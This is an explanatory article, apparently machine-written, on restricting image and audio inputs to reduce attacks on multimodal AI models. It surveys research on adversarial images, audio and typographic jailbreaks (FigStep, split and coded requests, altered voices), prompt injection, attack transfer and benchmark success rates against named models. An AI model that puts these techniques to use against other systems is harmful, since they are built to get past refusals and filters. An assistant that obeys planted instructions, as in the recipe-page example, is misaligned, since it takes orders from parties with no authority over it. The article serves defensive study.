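# Restricting image and audio inputs to reduce attacks on AI models

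## How models take in images and sound, and what restricting them means

Modality restriction means removing, reducing or rerouting image or audio input before an AI model processes it. A modality is a kind of input, such as text, image or audio. Many large AI models that once read only text now also accept photographs, screenshots and recordings, and each kind of input gives an attacker another way to make the model misbehave. Restricting a modality blocks or limits attacks through it, but also makes the model somewhat less useful.

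### From pixels to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and its layers operate on the sequence of vectors. A vision-language model also accepts images, which it must convert into vectors of the same kind. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts: an encoder that turns the image into vectors, a projector that converts those vectors to the size the language model expects, and the language model itself.

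Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a family of models whose weights anyone can download processes an image. Software first resizes the image so that it will produce no more than a set number of vectors, between 70 and 1,120. The encoder then cuts the resized image into square patches, 16 pixels on a side, so each colour patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. In the standard method, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the encoder multiplies this list by a learned matrix and adds a code for the patch's position, and further layers then mix information between patches. Finally, Gemma's encoder pools each block of three by three patches into one vector, which covers 48 by 48 pixels.

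A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, for example, is too large for a budget of 280 vectors. Each vector covers a block of 48 by 48 pixels, so the budget allows 280 × 48 × 48 = 645,120 pixels, and the software multiplies each side by √(645,120 / 12,000,000), or about 0.232. Rounding down to multiples of 48 leaves an image of 912 by 672 pixels, which yields 19 × 14 = 266 vectors. This removes about 95% of the pixels before the encoder starts. A defence that shrinks images therefore extends what the model's software already does.

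The projected vectors are then combined with the text vectors. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the result as one list, with the image vectors first, and the same layers process the whole list. Nothing in this design stops an image vector from steering the model as a typed word would. If a model treats an instruction in a photograph differently from the same instruction typed, it learned to do so in training.

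### From sound waves to vectors

An audio-language model takes in sound directly, without a separate transcript. A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a typical way to process one. The system converts the recording to 16,000 measurements a second, then computes a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency band has at each moment. The spectrogram has 128 bands, spaced to match human hearing, and a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder compresses the columns sixteenfold, so each resulting vector covers about 160 milliseconds and a minute of sound becomes 375 vectors. These vectors enter the same sequence as the text and any images.

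Other models take in sound differently. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that turns sound into 40 codes a second, drawn from a fixed set of 4,096, which the language model reads as it reads text tokens. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder. It cuts the raw waveform into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 measurements and projects each chunk straight into the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that the model's first three layers still form something like an encoder, learning a transformation that almost exactly captures the energies in a spectrogram. But a defender can't inspect or replace this encoder as a separate part.

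A voice assistant can also work in two stages, with a speech recogniser that writes a transcript and a language model that reads only the transcript. Tone of voice, accent and background noise then reach the language model only if the transcript records them. The operator can check the transcript with ordinary text filters. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that jailbreak prompts read aloud do particularly well where a system exposes no transcript for inspection. But the two-stage design moves part of the risk into the recogniser, which is itself a model that can err. Google DeepMind (2026) lists hallucination, the production of content that the input does not support, among the possible limitations of its dedicated transcription models.

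### What an attacker can reach and what testers have tried

A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can supply input. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) trace the larger attack surface of multimodal models to two sources. Each encoder has its own weaknesses, often inherited from earlier image or sound classifiers, and the step that combines the modalities adds more. Of the 65 studies the survey tabulates, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio, so claims about sound rest on much less research.

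Two more terms help to state the case for restriction. The reachable context space is every input that anyone can cause a deployed model to receive. This space can be very large. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, accepts up to about 8.4 hours of audio in a single prompt, in any of eleven file types, according to Google Cloud's page for the model. The assessed bounds are the part of the space that safety tests covered.

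The argument for removing image and audio inputs is that good test results are evidence only about inputs like the ones tested. If testers used mainly text, we learn little from their results about how the model responds to the same request in a photograph or a voice recording. Removing images and sound narrows the range of possible inputs without narrowing the range tested, so a larger share of what the model receives in use resembles what the testers tried.

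Robotics has a similar idea. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the term "operational design domain" for a certified set of conditions, outside which every later guarantee lapses. Restricting a language model's inputs gives weaker assurance, because a safety test covers a finite sample of prompts and certifies nothing about the rest. Text alone allows far more inputs than any test can cover, and images and sound add more. Restriction therefore brings a model closer to the conditions it was tested under, but does not limit it to conditions that have been shown to be safe.

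The premise that tests covered mainly text also needs checking for each model, and it is weak for images. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports an automated image safety evaluation alongside the text ones. The public record for audio is less complete. The same model accepts audio, but the card lists no audio safety result. The card presents its list of evaluations as partial, so Google may have run audio tests without reporting them there. The Gemma 4 report likewise names text and image inputs when it describes "minimal policy violations", although three of the five models also accept audio. *AudioGuard* (2026) finds that earlier audio safety benchmarks typically cover a single threat or a narrow class of attacks, and that many leave out sounds other than speech.

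OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), however, describes safety tests of two voice models using real users' recordings and synthetic speech. OpenAI also had red teamers, people whose job is to attack a system before release, try distorted audio. The argument from untested inputs is much weaker for a product tested this way than for a model whose developer reports nothing on sound.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

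A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a school's quiz assistant refuses to give an answer until the pupil has tried the question. A pupil, the attacker in this case, types a request for the answer and gets a refusal. The pupil then submits a photo of the same request on a sheet of paper and gets the answer.

In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker plants an instruction in content that the model reads for a user. For example, a cook asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page. The page's author has added a line telling any AI reader to reply in French, and the assistant writes the summary in French. Replying in French is harmless, so the attack didn't have to overcome a refusal. It worked because the model followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give one.

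The distinction matters because images can affect the two in opposite directions. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models two incompatible instructions, one typed and one written in an image. One might ask for a sentence about a cat and the other for a sentence about a dog. The models followed either kind of instruction almost perfectly when it appeared alone, so they could read the images. When the two conflicted, the models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often, depending on the model. This instruction-following gap is the measured tendency of models to obey an instruction more readily when it is given as text than as an image or speech.

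Zhang and colleagues reconcile this with the many reports of successful image jailbreaks by treating refusal and obedience as separate behaviours, both weaker for images. Weaker refusal helps the pupil with the photograph, while weaker obedience hinders whoever planted the instruction in the recipe page. A rule that converts every image to text may therefore restore some refusals but also make models more likely to obey planted instructions, since they obey instructions most readily in text.

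The gap is an average tendency, and some attacks still succeed. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that giving six models documents as images made them less likely to follow planted commands to append a marker or change the answer's format. But one of the six still obeyed commands to replace the answer in about 78% of cases.

### Four kinds of restriction

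A developer can switch an input off, so that the model accepts no images or no sound. The developer can also apply an input transformation, such as resizing, compression or filtering, which may destroy a hidden signal but leave the content recognisable. A third option is to convert the input to text, using a caption, text recognition or a transcript, so that the language model never receives the original pixels or sound. With routing by source, the developer chooses a channel according to who supplied the content, and sends outsiders' material through one where the model is less likely to follow instructions.

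Turning off image input can conflict with other defenses. Zhang and colleagues propose a routing scheme that sends untrusted text to the model as a typographic image, meaning an image of readable text. The scheme needs image input switched on, and it does not protect against attacks that arrive as images.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful behaviour according to a stated judge. The rate depends heavily on the judge, and studies count successes differently, so their rates are seldom directly comparable. In one of their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues count a success whenever the model calls the attacker's chosen software function, regardless of the call's details. Feng and colleagues ask another language model whether a response is unsafe. They also count their strongest attack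 as successful if any of many spoken versions of a request works, so its score reflects the number of tries as well as the model's weakness.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Researchers therefore also report the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Feng and colleagues found that a cautionary system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) cut the average attack success rate across ten open audio-language models from 24.5% to 6.4%, taken over five attacks and plain spoken requests, but raised the benign refusal rate from 17.1% to 46.1%.

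Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to calculate an adversarial perturbation, a small change to pixels or sound that pushes the output in a chosen direction and is often too slight for people to notice. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Of the studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access, with the rest in between or mixed.

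An attacker may compute a perturbation on a model with public weights and then send it to a closed model. If the perturbation also works on the closed model, the attack has transferred. Shared components could make transfer easier, and encoders are a plausible case because developers reuse them. Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5-Omni, which come from different companies, both use vision encoders from the SigLIP family.

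The hardest test of any restriction is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. A filter that stops existing attacks may fail as soon as someone optimises an attack against it. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran automated searches directly against their image-rendering defence, and paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attempts to break it. Many defences have been tested only against fixed lists of known attacks, and a low attack success rate on such a list can greatly overstate the protection a system would have in use.

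## Why pixels and sound waves give an attacker more room than text

An attacker can choose from vastly more possible images and recordings than text messages of ordinary length. Pixel and sound values also vary almost continuously, unlike text, so an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes will push its output in a chosen direction.

### Counting the possible inputs

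A bit is a yes-or-no choice, so an input of b bits can take 2^b different forms. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three 8-bit values per pixel, holds 512 × 512 × 3 × 8 ≈ 6.3 million bits. Thirty seconds of sound, at 16,000 measurements a second and 16 bits per measurement, holds about 7.7 million. Choosing one token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a message of 1,000 tokens holds about 17,000 bits. The image holds almost 380 times as many bits as the message, and the recording more than 460 times as many.

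An attacker who wants the image to look normal can use only part of this freedom. Suppose each colour value may move by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. Each value then has 17 options instead of 256, or about 4.1 bits instead of 8. That still leaves the attacker roughly 3.2 million bits.

These counts overstate the difference because the language model never receives the raw values. Resizing can remove most of a large photograph's pixels before the encoder starts, and the encoder maps many slightly different images to nearly the same vectors. Some designs discard much more. Apertus 1.5 converts each second of sound into 40 codes of 12 bits each, so thirty seconds of sound reaches its language model as 40 × 30 × 12 = 14,400 bits, slightly less than the 1,000-token message.

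Most models pass vectors to the language model instead of codes, and a vector can hold more information. A vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 8,192 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. That is an upper limit, because an encoder can't produce every possible vector and the language model may not use every bit of each number. How close an attacker can get to the limit depends on the encoder.

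### Following the gradient

A huge number of possible inputs is little help to an attacker who can only guess. Attacking with text is close to guessing, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Replacing one token with another can change the output abruptly, and the attacker has to try many replacements to find a useful one.

A pixel, by contrast, can become very slightly brighter, and the model's output then shifts very slightly too. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of that shift for every pixel at once. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, write the attacker's problem in a general form:

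x* = argmin_{x ∈ X} Σ_{c ∈ C} L(M(x, c), B(c))

Here x is an image, and X is the set of images the attacker may use, such as all those within a certain distance of an ordinary photograph. The text c accompanies the image, and C is a collection of such texts. M(x, c) is the model's output for the image and text together, and B(c) is the output the attacker wants. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from the wanted output. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted output, so it falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The image x* is the one in X with the smallest total loss over all the texts in C.

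Suppose the attacker wants an assistant to answer everything in French. B(c) is then a French answer to the question c. The attacker starts from some image, computes the loss, changes each pixel slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. If a change takes the image outside X, the attacker moves it back in. Because the sum covers many questions, the finished image tends to work on questions the attacker never tried. For an attack through sound, x is a waveform and the rest of the formula stays the same.

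### What optimised images achieved

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks meant to make small open models produce a chosen toxic word or phrase. Two automated text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens, succeeded in 0% to 8% of attempts against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output. Optimised images succeeded in every attempt against the vision-language models LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter.

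The comparison favours image attacks, since the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. The judge was also crude, because it counted an attack as successful whenever the toxic words appeared, even if the model's output then rejected them.

The weak text results did not show that text was safe, because the attacks often failed even when a solution existed. Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on an older model, GPT-2, using puzzles they had already solved by brute force. The better attack solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The researchers conjectured that better search methods would break text-only models too.

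That proved right the same year, when Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a text attack that uses gradients to suggest which tokens to replace. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) recounts that GCG produced strings on open models that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

Bailey and colleagues compared optimised images with GCG on a version of LLaVA built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They tried to make the model output a fixed sentence, leak the user's text through a software command, comply with harmful requests, and answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

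| Attacker's goal | Image, each value changed by at most 8 of 255 steps | Image, any change allowed | Text (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output a fixed sentence | 99% | 100% | 13.5% |
| Leak the user's text | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 92% | 64% | 82% |
| Hold a false belief | 5% | 85% | not tested |

The advantage of images over text depends on the attacker's goal. For jailbreaks it was small, and the text attack beat the unrestricted image. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the unrestricted image was fitted so closely to the opening words of the target reply that the model never went on to answer the request. Images did much better when the attacker needed exact control of the output, as in a prompt injection that must produce a working software command. The false-belief result is the least certain because it rests on 20 test questions.

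Attackers with access to the weights have continued to succeed against newer open models. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images to attack dozens of vision-language models and jailbroke every one. Safety training of the underlying language model didn't slow the attack. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, found that altered pixels also made LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision less accurate at answering questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, so a model's accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to its resistance.

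### How much output each input bit controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed that an attack's strength depends on how the number of dimensions the attacker controls compares with the number needed to specify the output. To test this, Fort skipped the encoder and directly altered the vectors at the start of a prompt. The target was a string of random tokens, which the model had to reproduce exactly. Across eight models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the results fitted a simple law:

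t_max = κ f a / n

The attacker alters *a* vectors, controlling a fraction *f* of the numbers in each, and the same alteration must work on *n* different prompts, each with its own target. The result *t_max* is the target length, in tokens, at which half the attempts succeed. The constant *κ* ranged from about 24 to 128 across models, so an attacker who fully controlled one vector could dictate roughly the next 24 to 128 tokens.

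In the smallest model of Pythia, a family of open research models, each vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits in total. One vector controlled about 24.2 output tokens, and each token takes log₂(50,304) ≈ 15.6 bits to specify, so the attacker controlled about 378 bits of output. The attacker therefore used about 22 bits of input to control each bit of output (8,192 / 378). Across the Pythia family, this ratio stayed between 15 and 25.

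Fort also attacked the same small model by replacing tokens. Controlling one output token required replacing about eight input tokens, or about 8 bits of input per bit of output. The text attack was more efficient per bit, but the vector attack was stronger overall because a vector holds about 500 times as many bits as a token. Fort concluded that turning input into tokens is a powerful defence because it leaves the attacker so few choices.

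If the law holds for images, halving the number of image vectors should halve the length of text an attacker can dictate. But a jailbreak may need very little dictated text. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model began its reply with harmful words, it continued without further help. An image cut from 280 vectors to 70 could still give an attacker far more control than a jailbreak needs.

Fort's figures probably overstate what a real image can do. Fort could set the vectors to any values, while an image must pass through an encoder that can produce only some of those values. Fort also notes that the models may not use all 16 bits of each number, which would lower the true ratio of input to output bits.

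### Whether smaller images should be safer

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model with more input values is inherently easier to fool. If it is, shrinking an image should in theory make attacks harder, even when resizing doesn't destroy a hidden signal.

A simple calculation suggests that an attacker can change a model's score more when an image has more pixels. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and each weight has a size of about 1/√n, which keeps the score at a similar scale for images of any size. If an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the total change is n × ε/√n = ε√n. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples n and so doubles the effect, even though each pixel changes no more than before. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel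 and colleagues studied real network designs and showed that untrained networks with random weights become more sensitive to their inputs as the number of dimensions grows, according to *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018).

The weights of a trained network are not random, though. Suppose someone enlarges a small picture by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels. The larger picture has more values but no new content. A model that averages each block reacts to a change of ε per pixel exactly as it did before the enlargement, so the added pixels don't make it more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends mainly on how the images of each class are distributed, and that dimension is secondary.

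They also prove a theorem that makes the disagreement precise. It considers images whose values run from 0 to 1, and a classifier that assigns a certain class to no more than half of all possible images. Take a random image from that class. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, or a small change can make it do so, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

Here n is the number of values in the image, and γ is the average squared change per value that the attacker may make. U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the space of possible images, so it is large when the class is packed into a small region. If U stays fixed while n grows, the probability approaches 1, so larger images become almost certain to be vulnerable. The formula gives no such guarantee if U grows fast enough with n.

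For the 512 by 512 image, n is 786,432. If a typical value changes by 1% of its range, γ is 0.0001 and the subtracted term is about U × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so the guarantee disappears if the class fills less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁹ share of the space. The number of possible images of this size has about 1.9 million digits, and a 10⁻¹⁰⁹ share of them is still a number only 109 digits shorter. Photographs of cats could easily make up a smaller share than that.

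Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested both the assumption and its consequence. They scaled the same high-resolution images down to several sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the subject. As resolution rose, the share of the space that each class occupied shrank exponentially. Real images therefore violate the assumption that U stays bounded, and the theorem does not explain why they are vulnerable.

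Yet attacks became easier as resolution rose, in that a given success rate required a smaller average change per pixel. This held across varied network designs, including some hardened against attack. Forcing one particular wrong answer required only slightly larger changes than causing any error, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

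These experiments are some evidence that smaller images are harder to attack. However, they tested image classifiers, and no settled theory predicts how large the benefit would be for a vision-language model.

An attack's success also depends on which input values the attacker can change. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) distinguishes the size of a model's input from the number of dimensions an attacker may alter. In Bailey and colleagues' tests with square patches, a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of the image, made LLaVA output the fixed sentence in 95% of cases, while a patch of 40 by 40 pixels never did. Leaking the user's text, a more complex task, needed a larger patch. It worked in only 4% of cases with the 60-pixel patch but 79% with an 80-pixel one. Because control appeared abruptly once the patch was large enough, a modest reduction in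 what the attacker controls may do nothing unless it crosses such a threshold.

### Whether the attacks reach closed models

The optimised images described so far came from attackers who had the model's weights. An attacker targeting a closed model has to optimise images on a different model and rely on the attack transferring.

Early attempts to make attack images work across models mostly failed. Bailey and colleagues optimised one image against two models at once and reached success rates of 99.8% and 80.6%, but 0% on a third. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested more than 40 open models and found that images built on one model, or on eight together, barely affected any others, even those with the same encoder or language model.

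Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked one model, then tested the same attack on others that had the same starting weights but additional training data. A harmfulness score for those models rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model originally attacked. Further training on the same data weakened the effect, which almost disappeared after two extra passes. But an image built using eight close relatives of a target model worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack. A company that lightly retrains a public model and keeps the result private may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks built on the public version.

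Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images made to jailbreak some models may fail on others because images offer too much freedom. Jailbreaking eight models together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, so a single image can apparently be fitted to the peculiarities of all eight and still not work on a ninth. If so, the large number of possible images helps an attacker who has the target model's weights but hinders one who doesn't.

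*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. Models learn similar responses to the same text, so an attack written in text can carry over from one model to another. An image acts more like a direct change to a model's internal vectors, and each model arranges those in its own way. The paper illustrates this with two networks that give identical outputs for every input, but the second network's internal vectors are a random rotation of the first's. A change to the vectors that is perfectly aimed at the first network points in an essentially random direction in the second. Its effect on the second network is typically about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. When H is 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

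Real models differ by more than a rotation, but experiments supported the idea. Gupta and colleagues found that models' image vectors were dissimilar just after the projector, the part that fits them to the language model. When they optimised the projector's output vectors directly, the attacks did transfer. This suggests that the projector, which developers usually train separately for each model, gives some accidental protection. That protection may not last, because other researchers they cite argue that models' internal vectors grow more alike as the models get larger.

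Attackers have since found ways to make image attacks transfer better between models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, found that an optimised image combined with an optimised string of text transferred between open models better than either did alone. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, used a single image built on one open model. They reduced the image's freedom by favouring patterns that survive small changes to the picture, and they rewarded replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. On the SafeBench benchmark, the attack succeeded in 71% of cases on average across five other open models, compared with 41% for the requests without an attack. An earlier attack that combined an image with text succeeded in 98% of cases on the model used to build it but only 20% on the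 other five, less than the requests alone.

Some of this gain came from the text, because the attack also reworded the request, but the image still made a large difference. On a second benchmark, AdvBench, Cui and colleagues tested the reworded text alone on four of the open models. Plain requests succeeded in about 6% of cases, the reworded text in about a quarter, and the reworded text with the image in 58%.

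The effect on closed models was smaller. The success rate rose from 26% to 39% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of this test, and part of the gain may again come from the rewording. All three models are small, and their makers have since released more capable ones. In tests on open models, the attack generally transferred less well to larger models, so these results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

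Closed models appear more exposed to attacks that change what they recognise in an image, for example by making a model describe a cat as a dog. Cui and colleagues treat these attacks as a separate line of research and cite Li and colleagues (2025), who claim in their title a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Bailey and colleagues point out that these attacks change what an image appears to show, whereas their own hide an instruction in it, and that the methods for one don't simply carry over to the other. An operator whose product relies on reading images correctly may therefore face a greater risk from optimised pixels than one worried only about jailbreaks.

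An attacker without the weights may not need optimised pixels to jailbreak a model. In Cui and colleagues' tests on SafeBench, typographic images succeeded in 67% of cases on the same five open models, almost as often as the optimised image. However, each request needed its own typographic image.

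## How requests written in images or spoken aloud get past text safeguards

An attacker without a model's weights can write a forbidden request in a picture or say it aloud, and the model may answer it when it would have refused the same words as typed text. These attacks take little skill and work on some closed models as well as open ones.

### Why text safeguards miss these requests

Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they may also run a filter, a separate program that checks each message before the model answers. A filter that reads only the text field misses any writing inside an image. An attacker can therefore put the harmful request in an image and type something bland, such as a question about the picture, and the filter will let the message through.

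The model still receives the image, so its refusal training could stop the attack. But *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually do this training on text. Whether the model refuses a request in an image then depends on how closely its internal vectors for the image match those for the same words typed. *Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the match is often poor in open models, because developers train the image encoder and the language model separately and then join them without fully aligning the two. A model may therefore understand a request in a photograph well enough to answer it, but not recognize it as the kind of request it was trained to refuse.

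If this explanation is right, refusal training that includes images should help. Jia and colleagues tested such training on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. Further training on safe and unsafe image requests cut one text-in-image attack's success rate from 15.5% to zero.

Speech creates the same problem when the system makes no transcript. A text filter then has nothing to check, and the model itself may not refuse the request, because it may have learned to refuse mainly from typed examples.

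### The main kinds of attack

In the earlier quiz assistant example, the pupil who photographed a written request used a typographic image, the simplest kind of image attack. FigStep, the best-known typographic attack, pairs an image of the request with a typed message that looks harmless.

A pupil can also type half of the request and put the other half in the picture, so that neither half looks like a request for the answer. An attack called HIMRD splits harmful requests this way. Another attack, CS-DJ, surrounds the request with unrelated pictures to distract the model from the harmful part. Related attacks shuffle or blend images so that they look unlike anything in the safety training. Finally, the pupil could write the request in a simple code and ask the assistant to decode it first, as the MML attack does.

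Feng and colleagues group audio attacks by what the attacker changes. An attacker can change the words, for example by wrapping the request in a story or burying it among harmless tasks. An attacker can also keep the words but change the voice's accent, emotion, age, gender or speed, or process the finished recording by adding noise or an echo, shifting the pitch or compressing the file. In earlier work that Feng and colleagues review, synthetic non-native accents got past refusals more often than native ones, and moderately expressed emotion also raised the success rate.

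### The same request as text and as an image

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested how much the form of a request matters by sending three models the same words twice, once typed and once as a picture. They drew three samples of 140 harmful English requests, used machine translation to cover seven languages, and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

On GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, attacks in some languages succeeded far more often when the request was in an image instead of text. The success rate rose from 2% to 21% in Slovenian and from 1% to 32% in Valencian, but only from 1% to 5% in English. Translating a request or putting it in an image did little alone, but doing both was much more effective, which fits the idea that refusals are weakest where training examples are scarcest. The text and image versions used the same translations, so bad translation alone can't explain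 the difference.

Images raised the success rate in 19 of the 21 model-language pairs. Both exceptions involved Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, whose rate stayed at 5% in German and fell from 11% to 4% in English. Averaged over the three models, English requests succeeded in 4% of cases as images and about 5% as text, so an attacker working in English would have needed one of the more elaborate methods to gain anything from using images.

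Downer and colleagues tried one such method on four older open models. They took existing sets of harmful text requests and moved only the harmful words into an image. When the models understood these requests, they refused them less often than the typed versions. Refusals fell most for medical requests, most of which the models had refused as text. They fell less for hate speech requests and one set of cyberattack requests, few of which the models had refused as text.

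The models often failed to interpret the images. On a control set of harmless questions, they correctly interpreted nearly every typed version but noticeably fewer when the key words were in an image. Reading images poorly gives a weak model some accidental protection, which it will lose as its reading improves.

### Success rates on ten models

Jia and colleagues compared 13 published attacks in a benchmark called OmniSafeBench-MM. Eight of the attacks need no access to the model's weights. The benchmark contains harmful requests in 50 categories, each phrased as a question, a command or a statement. A language model wrote the requests, and an image generator drew a picture to match each one.

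The benchmark's judge scores each reply for harm (from 1 to 10), for how fully it does what the user asked (from 1 to 5), and for detail (from 1 to 5). The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if all three scores are at least 3. If a model agrees to help but gives only vague generalities, the attack therefore does not count.

Reported success rates are much lower under this rule. Five white-box attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded in 15% to 63% of cases. Under Carlini and colleagues' looser rule, optimised images succeeded every time against the same family of models.

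The table shows success rates for four black-box attacks, one of each kind described above.

| Model | Writing in an image (FigStep) | Split request (HIMRD) | Distraction (CS-DJ) | Coded request (MML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2% | 5.1% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 30.6% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 13.9% | 17.4% | 23.4% | 52.2% |
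| Doubao-Seed 1.6 Flash | 24.3% | 33.1% | 47.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL (open) | 30.9% | 7.5% | 38.1% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 3 (open) | 28.3% | 44.3% | 21.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (open) | 44.5% | 24.5% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| GLM-4.1V (open) | 51.3% | 43.1% | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| Kimi-VL (open) | 39.9% | 19.9% | 39.5% | 10.3% |

FigStep succeeded more often against every open model than against any closed one. Jia and colleagues suggest that open systems lack strong filters for text in images. If so, the rates for closed models partly reflect the filters around them, while the rates for open models reflect the model alone. An operator who runs an open model without adding a filter should expect attack success rates closer to those in the lower half of the table.

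No single attack worked best on every model. The coded request succeeded in about half of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus but almost never on DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2's replies averaged only 1.2 out of 5 for doing what the user asked, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5 and 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-VL2 probably couldn't decode the request, so its low rate is weak evidence that it is safe. The attack also had fairly low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much more capable, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make a model easier to jailbreak.

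Jia and colleagues report how often each attack worked but give no success rates for the same requests typed plainly, so their results don't show how much of the success came from the image.

### Why another study found much higher rates

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) included a typed baseline and found that some models that almost never complied with typed harmful requests did so more than 75% of the time when the researchers changed the form of the requests. A variant of FigStep that breaks up the harmful words reached a compliance rate of 89% on Meta's two Llama 4 models.

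Most of the contrast with OmniSafeBench-MM comes from the subject of the requests. The 89% applies to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On general harms, such as hate speech and illegal drugs, the same variant reached at most 40.8%. Ordinary FigStep succeeded against Llama 4 on 75% of the weapons requests but only 9.1% of the general ones, a rate that would not stand out in Jia and colleagues' table. The attack and the judge were the same in both cases, so the subject alone made an eightfold difference.

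The choice of models also affects the results. Kumar and colleagues found GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V much more resistant than Llama 4, with peak success rates of 17% to 24% on the weapons requests, although another passage in the paper contradicts these figures by putting all models above 70%. Only GPT-4o has image results in both studies. Jia and colleagues, who used it to test defences, measured a 9.7% success rate for FigStep with no defence in place. The two studies' results for GPT-4o do not differ much, but the coded request, which Kumar and colleagues did not try, succeeded against it in 56.6% of cases.

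Kumar and colleagues also dropped types of prompt that had worked poorly against the models they meant to test, which raises the average success rate. Their judge, GPT-4.1, labelled each reply only as appropriate or inappropriate. It counted 305 of Llama 4 Scout's replies as successful attacks, including 155 that gave instructions with a warning. Under Jia and colleagues' rule, such replies would count only if they were also detailed enough to use.

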